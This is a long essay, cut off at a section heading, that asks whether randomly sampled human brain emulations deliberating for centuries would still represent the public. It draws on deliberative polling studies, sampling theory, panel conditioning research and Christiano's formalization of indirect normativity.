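# Would Copied Minds That Reflect for Centuries Still Represent the People They Were Copied From?

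## A proposal to let copied people think for centuries on humanity's behalf

Several philosophers and AI researchers have suggested that humanity should work out what it values before it makes irreversible decisions, such as how to settle other star systems. That could take a very long time. One option would be to give the work to computer copies of human minds, which might run far faster than the brains they came from and live through centuries while everyone else waited a few months. If the copies came from a random sample of the public, their conclusions might also seem to carry the public's authority.

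The idea draws on two bodies of work that developed separately. For decades, political scientists have brought random samples of citizens together to talk and measured how their opinions change. Writers on the long-term future have asked how a civilization could make good decisions, and whether minds running on computers could help.

### Citizens chosen by lot

A pollster who wants to know what forty million adults think cannot ask them all, so the usual method is to pick some at random. Every adult then has a known chance of being selected and, in the simplest design, the same chance. Neither the pollster's preferences nor anyone's eagerness to be heard affects who is selected. Such a sample tends to resemble the population in every trait, including those nobody thought to measure, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows.

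A mini-public is a group of ordinary citizens chosen by lot to discuss a public question and give a judgement on it. Some mini-publics, such as citizens' juries, usually finish with agreed recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey the members individually before and after they deliberate and publish the answers, so the group doesn't need to reach a verdict. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in 1988, and organisers have since used it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

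A deliberative poll starts like any other poll, with interviewers giving a questionnaire to a random sample of people. The same people are then invited to spend a weekend together. Beforehand, participants receive briefing material with the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory group with members from opposing sides normally vets this material so that neither side can later complain that it was biased. At the event, participants talk in small groups, each with a trained moderator who keeps the discussion going and stops the most confident people from dominating it. Each group also prepares questions for competing experts and politicians to answer in a full session. At the end, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again.

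Organisers can add more measurements. Fishkin and Luskin's *The Academic debate* described three questionnaires instead of two for Tomorrow's Europe, a poll with participants from across the European Union. The extra one, given on arrival, measures the effect of reading and talking at home. Many deliberative polls also have a control group, a separate random sample that answers the same questions without attending. Suppose support for a policy rises by 15 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group, perhaps because of something in the news. Then the event accounts for only about 11 points of the rise.

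A person's considered opinion is what they think after informed discussion. It often differs from what people told the pollster beforehand by enough to turn a minority view into a majority one. Stanford University describes the sample's changed answers as the conclusions the public would reach with better information and more engagement. Critics reply that once the sample's members have changed their minds, they no longer represent the public, which hasn't deliberated.

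### Copying a brain

An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Specialists use the words more strictly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a mere simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes and so behaves like the brain for the same reasons. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, while a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing. This difference is crucial for a copy that deliberates for centuries, because it would deal almost entirely with situations that no diary covers,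 and a model that only matched the person's past answers would have no particular reason to change its mind when that person would.

Nobody is close to emulating a human being. In 2025, as Zanichelli and colleagues reported, researchers had complete connectomes (maps of which neurons connect to which) only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. No one had recorded even 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. In September 2026, *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which covers more than 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.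 Programmers soon had the map "playing" video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies", because a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

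The puzzle about representation would remain even if engineers cleared all these obstacles, so we can assume they have, and that the sample was a good one. At the moment of copying, each emulation has the memories, beliefs, values and habits of its original, the living person it came from, and the same dispositions to learn, forget and be persuaded. Any later difference between the two then comes from what each has lived through rather than from a bad scan. The assumption covers only the moment of copying. A copy seems likely to start out with motives like those of its original, but 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* cautions that it might not keep them in such strange digital surroundings.

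### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known argument for taking a long time over humanity's values in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord would first make humanity safe from extinction and permanent collapse. After that, he argues, people can take as long as they need to consider which future would be best before they commit to one. Ord calls this period the long reflection. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, defended the same ideal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describing it as a stable and safe state of the world in which people could debate what makes a good life and a flourishing society.

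Much of the case for the proposal is based on past moral errors. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that if people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that it would be odd if the present generation were the first to have no comparable blind spot. The case also depends heavily on questions that look academic today. If the value of a population is its total welfare, a universe crowded with barely happy minds could be close to the best possible. On a rival view, which counts a life as a gain only when its welfare exceeds some threshold, the same universe could be a disaster.

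A reflection on this scale is hard to imagine in practice, because companies and governments would not pause for a thousand years while others thought. *For A Deep Reflection* acknowledges this and proposes letting AI do most of the reasoning, so that a few years might be enough. Emulations are another option, and their appeal is that the thinkers would at least begin as people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists taking part in a long reflection, or providing a "ground-truth" for human values, among the technology's possible long-term uses.

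### Christiano's hypothetical deliberator

Deliberators of this kind had already come up in discussions of how to specify an AI's goal. Anyone who gives a very capable AI a fixed goal has to write the goal down, and nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about. Indirect normativity, Nick Bostrom's term, is the attempt to point at the right values without listing them, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, as the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) was an attempt to define it exactly.

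Christiano, an AI safety researcher, built the definition from two mathematical objects. The first, H, is a description of a particular person's brain, inferred from recordings of that person. The second, T, is an ideal computer with no limits on speed or memory. In the imagined scenario, H uses T for as long as H likes, thinking and running whatever programs seem useful, and then enters a number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

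An AI can influence the outcome of this thought experiment because T is powerful enough to simulate the AI too. The people inside can watch how the AI reasons and behaves, and base the number on that. The AI needs only well-founded beliefs about the result, so it never has to run the whole process, which no real computer could do. Similarly, we can be confident that a decent person would still condemn torture after a thousand years of thought, without living through those years ourselves.

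Christiano did not think this solved the problem of controlling AI, and claimed only that it was the first precisely specified goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences". Readers raised objections in the comments on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the post that announced the essay on the forum LessWrong. One imagined a person shut in a box for life to settle a moral question, who grows resentful, perhaps becomes mentally ill after ten years, and gives the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the deliberator would have unlimited computing power, and would probably start by creating a very pleasant place to work and a community of its own copies or emulations of other people. Christiano added that values could also shift because someone who finds an infinitely powerful computer on their desk will realize that the situation is hypothetical, and may come to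 care rather more about hypothetical people.

Another reader doubted that one person could found a whole society of emulations and also prevent value drift, meaning changes in a person's values that good reasons do not explain. A further objection was that if human values are partly selfish, the deliberators may notice this and tell the AI to look after them instead of the living. Even perfect copying would not remove this problem. A copy could keep the wish "I want my life to go well" unchanged for centuries and still want something different from what the original wants, because "I" now refers to the copy.

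In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano later treated the boxed model of a human as mostly superseded, but kept what he called "explicit" extrapolation, which means finding out what someone values by seeing what they would actually do in a favourable environment. Later versions replaced the hypothetical person with real people. The AI keeps them safe, keeps their options open, lets them deliberate however they wish, and acts on the conclusions they reach. Christiano made this change because a powerful AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and because hypothetical people in circumstances very unlike real life might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

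One sketch of the later approach included a running check on the deliberators. At each short step, a person looks at who they have become and estimates how much of what they valued was lost. The AI's score is the product of the fractions retained at each step and a final rating of the outcome. Small losses compound, which makes the test severe. Three hundred years contain about 2.6 million hours, so if one part in a million were lost each hour, only about 7 percent would remain at the end. Keeping 90 percent would require an hourly loss below roughly four parts in a hundred million. Christiano expected problems with combining scores in this way, and one reason may be that nobody can judge their own changes that finely.

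Emulations remain relevant even after the move to real people. Christiano thought an actual process of reflection would probably end with most people becoming emulations, partly for the speed.

### Three hundred years in 110 days

Subjective time is time as the emulation lives through it. To get the time that passes outside, divide subjective time by the speed-up.

| Speed relative to a living person | Outside time for 100 subjective years | Outside time for 300 subjective years | Subjective time in one outside minute |
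|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 300 years | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 36.5 days | 110 days | 17 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 53 minutes | 2 hours 38 minutes | 1.9 years |

Assuming these speeds is as bold as assuming that minds can be copied. Running a mammal's brain even in real time, with simplified neurons, strains current computers, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Higher speeds would also leave living people less able to take part in the deliberation. If an emulation asks its original a question and gets a reply a minute later, it has waited most of a day at 1,000 times human speed, and almost two years at a million times.

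Christiano's 2012 deliberator was a single person, who can't serve as a sample of the public, but a mini-public can. Suppose a country draws 500 adults by lot, slightly more than the 466 who attended the National Issues Convention, an American deliberative poll, in 1996. Technicians copy all of them on the same day, and the originals go home. The 500 emulations share a comfortable virtual world with a good library, and their task is to work out what humanity should value and what it should do with its future. They run at 1,000 times human speed for 300 subjective years, which takes about 110 days of real time.

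Together the 500 copies will have lived 150,000 years. Each will have had 300 years to reflect, about 55,000 times as long as a weekend of deliberative polling allows. In this report, a "successor" is an emulation after its long reflection. The successor of a woman copied at 40 will have 340 years of experience, while the woman herself will be 40 or 41 and may not have thought about the matter for months. The successors will present their conclusions to a public that did not choose them and has hardly changed. Will they still represent the people they were copied from? If not, does that matter, or could their conclusions have a claim on the public anyway?

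## What it means for a sample to represent a population

Whether the 500 successors still represent the public depends on what "represent" means, and statisticians have argued about that since they began taking samples. In 1895, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær told the International Statistical Institute that studying part of a population could provide useful information about the whole if that part reflected the population in miniature (Statistics Canada, *The First Controversy*). According to *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021), some members thought this dangerous, and one objected that calculation could never replace real observation of the facts.

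Kiær thought of a good sample both as one chosen by a sound procedure, such as a random draw, and as one that looks like the population. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) explains how a sample can meet one standard without meeting the other. A sound procedure can't guarantee that the sample will look like the population. The National Comorbidity Survey, a large American study of mental illness, sampled about as randomly as was practical, but its sample was 47.5 percent men, compared with 49.1 percent of the population. The researchers adjusted for this by giving the men's answers slightly more weight.

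In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected the ways people use the phrase "representative sample". They covered non-scientific writing, the sciences outside statistics and, in *Representative Sampling, III* (1979), statistics itself. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists the six uses Kruskal and Mosteller found. Sometimes the word is unsupported praise for the data. It can also mean that no selective forces affected who got into the sample, that the sample is a miniature of the population, that its members are typical or ideal cases, or that it covers every relevant group, though not necessarily in proportion. Some authors use it as a placeholder for a sampling method that they describe later.

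A person who calls the successors representative could mean almost any of these. An admirer might even mean the "ideal case", humanity at its wisest, which is very different from a miniature of the public as it is. Chasalow and Levy concluded from the history that "representative" can rarely stand alone, and that anyone who uses the word should say in what way and of whom.

### Fair draw, mirror and counterfactual

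A sample that deliberates can represent a population in three main senses. It is a fair draw if everyone in the population had a known chance of selection. The mirror claim is that its members hold the public's views and values. The counterfactual claim is that the sample shows what the public would think if it deliberated under the same conditions. As Junius (2023) summarises it in *From representative to represented mini-publics*, Fishkin's argument for deliberative polls relies on the counterfactual claim, while the best-known objection, from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, relies on the mirror claim. These senses are easy to confuse because a good sample normally mirrors the public when it is drawn, and people only have to choose between them once the members start changing their minds.

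Suppose that in March a computer picked the 500 at random from a list of forty million adults. Nothing that happens to the 500 afterwards can change how the computer picked them. Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper did much to make random sampling the standard method, defined representativeness as a property of the sampling procedure. He imagined a statistician who calculates a range from each possible sample and states that the true figure for the population lies inside it. If such statements are wrong no more often than a limit fixed in advance, say 5 percent of the time, whatever the population is like, then, Neyman wrote, "I should call the method of sampling representative". On this definition, a particular sample can't lose its representativeness, because the term describes only the method.

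*Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) takes the opposite position, that representativeness is "a mutual property of a sample and a population" and not a property of a sampling technique. I see no need to choose between the two views, since Neyman was describing something close to a fair draw and the later paper is about likeness. Of the two, only likeness can disappear, and a change in either the sample or the population can end it. If a war broke out during the 110 days of the project, the public might change its mind while the emulations, in their sealed world, kept the opinions they held in March. Chasalow and Levy quote two epidemiologists, Nohr and Olsen, who call representativeness "time- and place-specific" and therefore always a historical concept.

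So people who complain that deliberation makes a sample unrepresentative must mean that its members no longer match the public or that their new views don't show what the public would think, not that the sample was badly drawn.

Even when a draw is fair, some of the people it picks may leave, and the group that remains is then not quite the group that was drawn. Suppose 100 of the 500 emulations quit during the second century, and 30 percent of the remaining 400, or 120 people, end up in favour of some proposal. The full sample's figure would have been 44 percent if all the quitters had ended up in favour, and 24 percent if none had. I will assume that all 500 stay.

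### Two urns

Some notation helps distinguish the mirror claim from the counterfactual claim. Let Y(0) be a person's view without deliberation, and Y(d) the view the same person would hold after deliberation of kind d. For a yes-or-no question, Y is 1 if the person is in favour and 0 if not, so the average of Y is the share in favour. Everyone has both values, even if nobody ever observes Y(d).

Neyman used a similar idea for experiments, picturing one urn of outcomes for each treatment. As Fienberg and Tanur (1995) point out, assigning treatments at random then exactly parallels drawing a random sample from a finite population. For the country of forty million, we can picture two urns, each with forty million slips. The slips in the first urn record what each adult thinks now, and those in the second record what each would think after deliberation of kind d. Picking 500 people at random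 and putting them through d is the same as drawing 500 slips from the second urn. The average of those slips is a good estimate of the average in the second urn, but we can't learn what is in the first urn from them, however many we draw.

Suppose that 60 percent of the public favours a proposal to start settling other star systems within a century, and so do 60 percent of the 500 copies when they begin. After 300 subjective years, 30 percent of the successors favour it. If we use that 30 percent as a measure of what the public thinks today, the error has two parts:

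Total error = (sample's average Y(d) − public's average Y(d)) + (public's average Y(d) − public's average Y(0))

The first bracket is sampling error. Its usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500), or about 4 percentage points. The second bracket is the effect of deliberation on the public as a whole. This effect doesn't depend on sample size, and we can estimate it as a drop of 30 points.

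| Number of people copied | Margin of error for the public's considered view | Expected gap from the public's present view |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 points | 30 points |
| 5,000 | 1.3 points | 30 points |
| 50,000 | 0.4 points | 30 points |
| All 40 million | 0 | 30 points |

The last row is the most useful one. If the technicians copied every adult in the country, there would be no sampling at all, and the successors would still disagree with their originals by 30 points. Whatever has gone wrong there, if anything has, it is not a fault in the sample. (The margins in the table assume that people reach their views independently. A group that talks for centuries doesn't meet that condition, and if its members pull one another in the same direction the true margin could be far wider.)

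Pollsters know that a large sample can have a large error. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt with 57 percent of the vote. Landon got 38 percent, as Zhao recounts. Chance alone would have shifted the result from a sample of that size by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the part of Mosteller and Elashoff's *Errors* on such cases, Mosteller noted a complaint that statisticians' emphasis on sampling error had led people to neglect other errors that are often more important. The *Digest* erred because the people who replied were unrepresentative of voters, whereas the organisers in the successors' case picked a representative group whose members then changed.

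Because of that difference, weighting would not help here, though pollsters can often repair an unbalanced sample that way, as the National Comorbidity Survey did with its men. We could count each of the 150 successors in favour twice and each of the 350 opponents as four-sevenths of a person, which gives 300 against 200, or 60 percent in favour again. But we would have taken those weights from an ordinary opinion poll, so the result would only repeat the poll and discard 300 years of thought.

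The mirror claim can also fail when the overall percentage in favour is unchanged. Of the original 500, 300 were in favour and 200 against. If 120 on each side switched, the successors would again be 60 percent in favour, though nearly half of them would have changed their minds. Perhaps the supporters used to be mostly young and are now mostly religious. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* makes the general point that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another. A match on one question is therefore weak evidence that the successors still think as the public does, and testing the mirror claim would require comparing reasons and priorities as well as totals.

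Copying makes it easier to measure how much deliberation changes each person's views. After a normal deliberative poll, nobody can find out what a participant would think now if they had stayed at home, which is why organisers use control groups. But each successor has an original who did stay at home. When the emulations finish, technicians can ask both the same question at the same time and get Y(d) and Y(0) for one person. This would show exactly how far each member of the sample had moved, but it would not help settle whether they still represent anyone.

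### People who change because someone asked

Survey researchers face a milder version of this problem. Many surveys now use panels, groups of people who answer questionnaires repeatedly, sometimes for years. Panel conditioning is the change that repeated interviewing causes in these people or in how they answer. Someone asked for an opinion on the speaker of the House of Representatives may start to notice news about the speaker and, by the next interview, know more than the neighbours they are supposed to represent.

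A large experiment in Germany found that surveying people more often had only a small effect on their later answers. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*, used a panel whose members normally got a questionnaire every two months. In spring 2020, they invited a random seven-eighths of the panel, 5,598 people, to answer an extra ten-minute questionnaire about the pandemic every week for 16 weeks. The other 799 carried on as usual. The two groups' later answers differed slightly, and only on questions directly related to the pandemic study.

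American results are similar. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes an experiment in which 10,855 panel members received six extra surveys about news and media over 11 months, while 1,000 others received none of them. Pew found no evidence that the extra surveys made people follow the news more or talk more about politics. But a separate comparison of new and long-standing members suggested that people became slightly more likely to register to vote soon after joining.

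Repeated interviews sometimes clearly change people's behaviour. Cornesse and colleagues describe a study by Bach and Eckman of a German employment panel, which compared unemployed members' answers with official records. The members were joining more government job programmes, not just becoming more willing to mention them, and each further interview increased the effect.

One explanation, which Sturgis and colleagues proposed in 2009, is that survey questions prompt panel members to think about the topic, read about it and discuss it with friends and family between interviews, so their attitudes become firmer and more consistent. That would make a panel a very weak form of deliberation. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, measured five broad attitudes in an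 Australian panel over four rounds of the same questions. The answers became a more valid measure of two attitudes and a less valid measure of one, with no significant change in the other two. Members also gave slightly more socially desirable answers over time, so some of what looks like reflection may be a wish to make a good impression.

Even a single earlier question can slightly affect people's later answers. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated six well-known political experiments with 13,163 people and found that asking for an opinion beforehand made the measured effects slightly smaller on average. Perhaps people like to stay consistent with what they have just said. If so, the questionnaire that opens a deliberative poll could slightly reduce the changes that organisers want to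 measure.

None of this lets us predict what centuries of reflection would do. The 16 German questionnaires took less than three hours altogether and supplied no arguments, so we can't reasonably extrapolate from them to 300 years. The panels are still useful because they show that a change in the sample is an error only relative to what one is trying to measure. Survey researchers treat conditioning as an error because they want Y(0), the opinions of people who have not spent years answering questionnaires. A member who has become unusually well informed therefore spoils their data, but would count as a success for the organiser of a deliberative poll.

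### Specifying 300 years

So the counterfactual claim looks like the safer one for the successors to make, but Y(d) is undefined until somebody specifies d.

The organisers of a weekend deliberation can publish the briefing material, the timetable and the instructions to moderators, so a sceptic can repeat the whole event with a new sample. "300 years of reflection" is a far vaguer description. It leaves open whether the emulations can read outside news or talk to their originals, whether they know that someone will act on their conclusions, and whether they may delete painful memories, raise children or invite copies of experts. Ten yes-or-no choices like these allow 1,024 arrangements, and twenty allow more than a million. Most of the choices would probably make little difference to most questions, but nobody knows which ones, because nobody has tried any of them.

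Suppose that support for settling the stars ends at 30 percent when the emulations live in a sealed world, and at 55 percent when they can speak to their originals once a subjective year. Each figure might be a good estimate of what the public would think under those conditions. There would then be no single answer to what the public would think after 300 years of reflection, because it would depend on the conditions.

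Anyone could in principle attend a weekend of discussion, but no living person can reflect for 300 years, so the conditions in d have to include being copied. The counterfactual claim is then about what the public would think if it consisted of emulations. Being an emulation might hardly affect people's views on some questions. But we would expect people to change their views on whether emulations should have the vote, or how much of the world's electricity should go to running them, on their first day as emulations, before they had heard any arguments.

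We could make the claim precise by defining d as exactly what the organisers did, including every book in the library. We would also have to say how a whole population could go through it, perhaps by imagining the forty million divided into 80,000 groups of 500. But the precise claim can be uninteresting. If a tobacco company wrote all the briefing material for a weekend on smoking, a random sample would give an accurate estimate of what the public would think after a weekend with that material, though no one would have any reason to care about the result. Sampling can't settle whether deliberation of kind d improves people's views.

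The organisers could do better by varying the conditions on purpose. If support ended between 28 and 33 percent in ten very different arrangements, including some designed by people who wanted the opposite result, the exact choice of d would matter much less, and it would be fair to say that reflection in general turns the public against the proposal. If support ranged from 10 to 80 percent, the organisers would have to defend one arrangement as the right one, which would require an argument about what good reflection is. Only deliberative polls have produced much evidence of this kind, and they last a few days.

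## How far opinions move in a few days of deliberation

A long weekend of discussion can cut support for a policy by more than half. One of the best-documented examples is America in One Room, a deliberative poll that Fishkin's team held at a Dallas hotel in September 2019, shortly before the American presidential primaries. The survey organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters, and all but three stayed to the end. Another 844 people served as a control group. From Thursday to Sunday, the participants alternated between small groups of about 13 and full sessions with experts. Before and after, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

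*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. A proposal qualified if at least 15 percent of Democrats were at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans were at the other. In each party, most of those who took a position also had to be on the same side as the party's most extreme members. Some of the changes in opinion were very large.

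| Proposal | Group | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government bond, usable at 18 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

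The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, the change was statistically significant compared with the control group. That count includes the trade agreement, where the gap did not narrow significantly but both parties ended up in favour. One exception was a Green New Deal, where support fell slightly in both parties, but more among Republicans, and the gap between their averages grew from 4.6 points to 5.0.

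People who started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 proposals. We would expect some of this anyway, because a person who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down. But participants moved significantly more than the control group, which had the same limits, on every proposal.

These results are usually presented as evidence against polarization, but the mirror claim depends more on whether the sample as a whole moved. If Republicans and Democrats had met halfway, overall support could have stayed the same. On the bond for newborns, Republican support fell too, from 15 to 5 percent, so the participants left Dallas much more opposed to the idea than the voters they were drawn from. On average across the polarized proposals, participants moved left on immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and right on the economy.

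A deliberative poll on pensions in Japan produced a similar reversal. It took place at Keio University in Tokyo on 28 and 29 May 2011, with 127 participants, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® on the Pension System in Japan*. One question was whether the earnings-related part of the pension should stay pay-as-you-go, with today's workers paying for today's pensioners, or become a funded system, in which workers' contributions are invested for their own retirement. Support for the funded system fell from 69 percent to 29 percent. Fishkin attributes the drop to participants realising how much investment risk they would carry themselves. After deliberating, more of them favoured a higher consumption tax to support the existing system.

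Chance can't explain a fall of 40 points, since the usual margin of error on the final figure is about 8 points, even with only 127 people. Self-selection is a more serious worry, because only about one in seventeen of the 2,143 people who answered the initial survey (Keio University DP Research Center, 2012) took part in the event. On this question, however, the participants' initial support was very close to the public's, since ordinary polls had also found support of nearly 70 percent.

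### Ten months later

Fishkin's team surveyed the America in One Room participants and the control group three more times, in July 2020, in the weeks before that year's presidential election, and just after it. Only the July survey repeated the policy questions. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July the participants had moved most of the way back to their original positions, and the remaining difference seemed to disappear once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group. The participants had also become much warmer towards the other party over the weekend, but this faded too.

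Fishkin and colleagues suggest that memories fade and that people go back to their usual friends and news sources. They do not think this undermines deliberative polls as a way of consulting the public, since the purpose of the polls is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That defence is reasonable, but it makes a considered opinion look rather like a product of the person's surroundings. Emulations who stayed in their virtual world for centuries would have no old surroundings to return to, so their opinions might not revert in the same way.

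Voting intentions, however, differed widely between participants and the control group. In October 2020, a year after the weekend in Dallas, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group, close to the real result, and by 28.2 points among the participants.

Oddly, the weekend had no clear lasting effect on people's policy views but a large effect on their votes. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the effect on votes to a "civic awakening". Ten months later, participants followed the campaign more closely than the controls and were more likely to think their own political opinions worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not known this any better at the end of the weekend, so they must have learned it afterwards. The effect on votes was concentrated among people with centrist or slightly left-of-centre views,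 especially those without a college degree.

The researchers found that dropouts had not made the two groups less alike, and that participants judged the government's response to the pandemic much as controls with similar policy views did. But the awakening accounts for only part of the difference. If every extra Biden supporter would otherwise have backed Trump, the 24-point larger lead means that about 12 in every 100 participants switched. The researchers estimated that the change in policy views over the weekend raised the chance of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points in the whole sample and about 6 points in the middle group. The other parts of the awakening had no significant effect on whom people intended to support. The participants had also agreed to spend a weekend in Dallas, so they may have differed from the controls in ways that nobody measured.

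Results from later events in the series are more mixed on how long opinions last. In America in One Room: Democratic Reform, more than 500 people discussed voting and elections online for about 12 hours in 2023. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up gives results from about three months later.

| Proposal | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
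| Restore voting rights to people released from prison | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots after each election | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |

About half of the original gain survived on the first and third proposals, and all of it on the second. These are favourable cases, because the follow-up covers only changes that were still significant compared with the control group. It does not give the number that had faded. Three months is also much shorter than ten, and these participants did not live through the last year of a presidential campaign after deliberating.

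In 2021, 962 people took part in a similar event on climate and energy, with 661 controls. The participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that a year later, before the 2022 congressional elections, how important participants considered climate change was much more closely tied to which party they wanted to control Congress. Among people who considered the issue most important, participants were about 10 percent more likely than controls to want a Democratic Congress. Among those who still considered it unimportant, participants were 23 percent less likely to want this. The event seems to have made people connect their votes with the issue they had discussed, since the researchers found no such effect for crime or democracy, which were not on the agenda.

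More than 400 first-time voters attended another event in July 2024. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* reports "some persistent opinion changes" in surveys taken before and after that year's election, including more commitment to bipartisan solutions on energy.

### Net change and individual change

When people change sides in opposite directions, their changes cancel out in the figures for overall support. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues tried to measure these changes in large online deliberative polls in *Beyond Polarization* (2026). Two of the polls, held with the technology company Meta, had control groups. The first, in 2022, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and 71 questions about safety and governance in virtual worlds. The second, in 2023, had 1,529 participants in four countries and 44 questions about generative AI.

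The researchers used a statistic called Kendall's tau, which depends on the order of people's answers and ignores their average. Take any two participants. If Ana was more in favour of a proposal than Ben before the event and still is afterwards, the pair has kept its order. If Ben is now more in favour, the pair has swapped. Tau is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped:

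τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs that swapped) / all pairs

If everybody moves two points up the scale, no pair swaps and tau is 1. If half the pairs swap, tau is 0.

On a typical question, tau was 0.248 for the participants and 0.296 for the controls in 2022, and 0.327 and 0.385 in 2023. The participants had the lower tau on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023, so deliberation almost certainly reshuffled people's opinions.

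The effect was small, however. The share of pairs that swapped is (1 − τ) / 2, which gives about 38 percent for participants and 35 percent for controls in 2022, and 34 and 31 percent in 2023. Deliberation therefore added only two or three swaps per hundred pairs. The controls merely answered the same questionnaire twice, yet showed most of the same reshuffling, presumably because many had no firm view on virtual worlds and gave a slightly different answer each time. If an emulation and its original disagreed by two points on a single question, that might be weak evidence that centuries of reflection had changed the emulation's view, because the original might have changed their own answer by as much a month later.

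Goyal and colleagues also measured how widely opinions were spread. Among the 2022 controls, the spread shrank on 69 of the 71 questions. Among the participants, it shrank on 43 and grew on 28, so discussion sometimes left people further apart. In 2023 it grew on only four of the 44 questions, so neither growing consensus nor growing division describes both events well.

### Information or discussion

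Any part of a deliberative poll might change someone's mind, from the briefing material to conversations over dinner. To find out which parts do, organisers have to vary them separately, and they have rarely done so.

In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues isolated the effect of formal discussion on the opinions of 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns. Half the participants discussed the expansion of an airport first and then the sharing of revenue between towns, and the other half discussed the topics in the reverse order. Halfway through, everyone had received the same invitation and briefing material, but only half had formally discussed each topic. Any difference between the halves at that point must therefore come from the formal discussion.

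Discussion accounted for much of the change on revenue sharing, but not on the airport. The researchers suggest that deliberation has larger effects on less prominent issues. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* points out that local people had already heard and argued about the airport before anyone invited them to take part. Few had thought much about revenue sharing. The results from Dallas fit this explanation less well, since opinions on immigration moved a long way even though it was among the most prominent issues in American politics. If prominence does matter, people's views on settling other star systems should be especially easy to change, because hardly anyone has had to defend one.

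Sandefur and colleagues published a larger test in 2022, from a deliberative poll in Tanzania on what to do with the country's natural gas. Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment and the New Haven one to support the claim that people who only receive information show "little or no opinion change". That claim is stronger than the New Haven study's conclusion, which was that formal discussion explained much of the effect on one issue but not on the other.

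*Beyond Polarization* also analysed what participants said in its third poll, a 2021 event with 617 people from American colleges and universities that had transcripts but no control group. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate 6,232 statements for how far they supported the proposal under discussion (from 0 to 2), how well the speaker backed them up with examples or anecdotes, and how new they were. When a group's average support rating was one point higher, its members' opinions typically moved about 1.6 points further in favour on the 0 to 10 scale, or 1.2 points for members who had said nothing about the proposal. The link was stronger in groups that gave more examples, but novelty made no detectable difference.

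This may not be cause and effect. People already persuaded by the briefing material would both speak in favour and later report a change of opinion, even if nobody in the group influenced anyone else. Silent members' opinions also moved, which suggests that the discussion itself mattered, though they had read the same material. If the discussion did matter, a person's final opinion depended partly on which group they happened to join.

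### Conformity and domination

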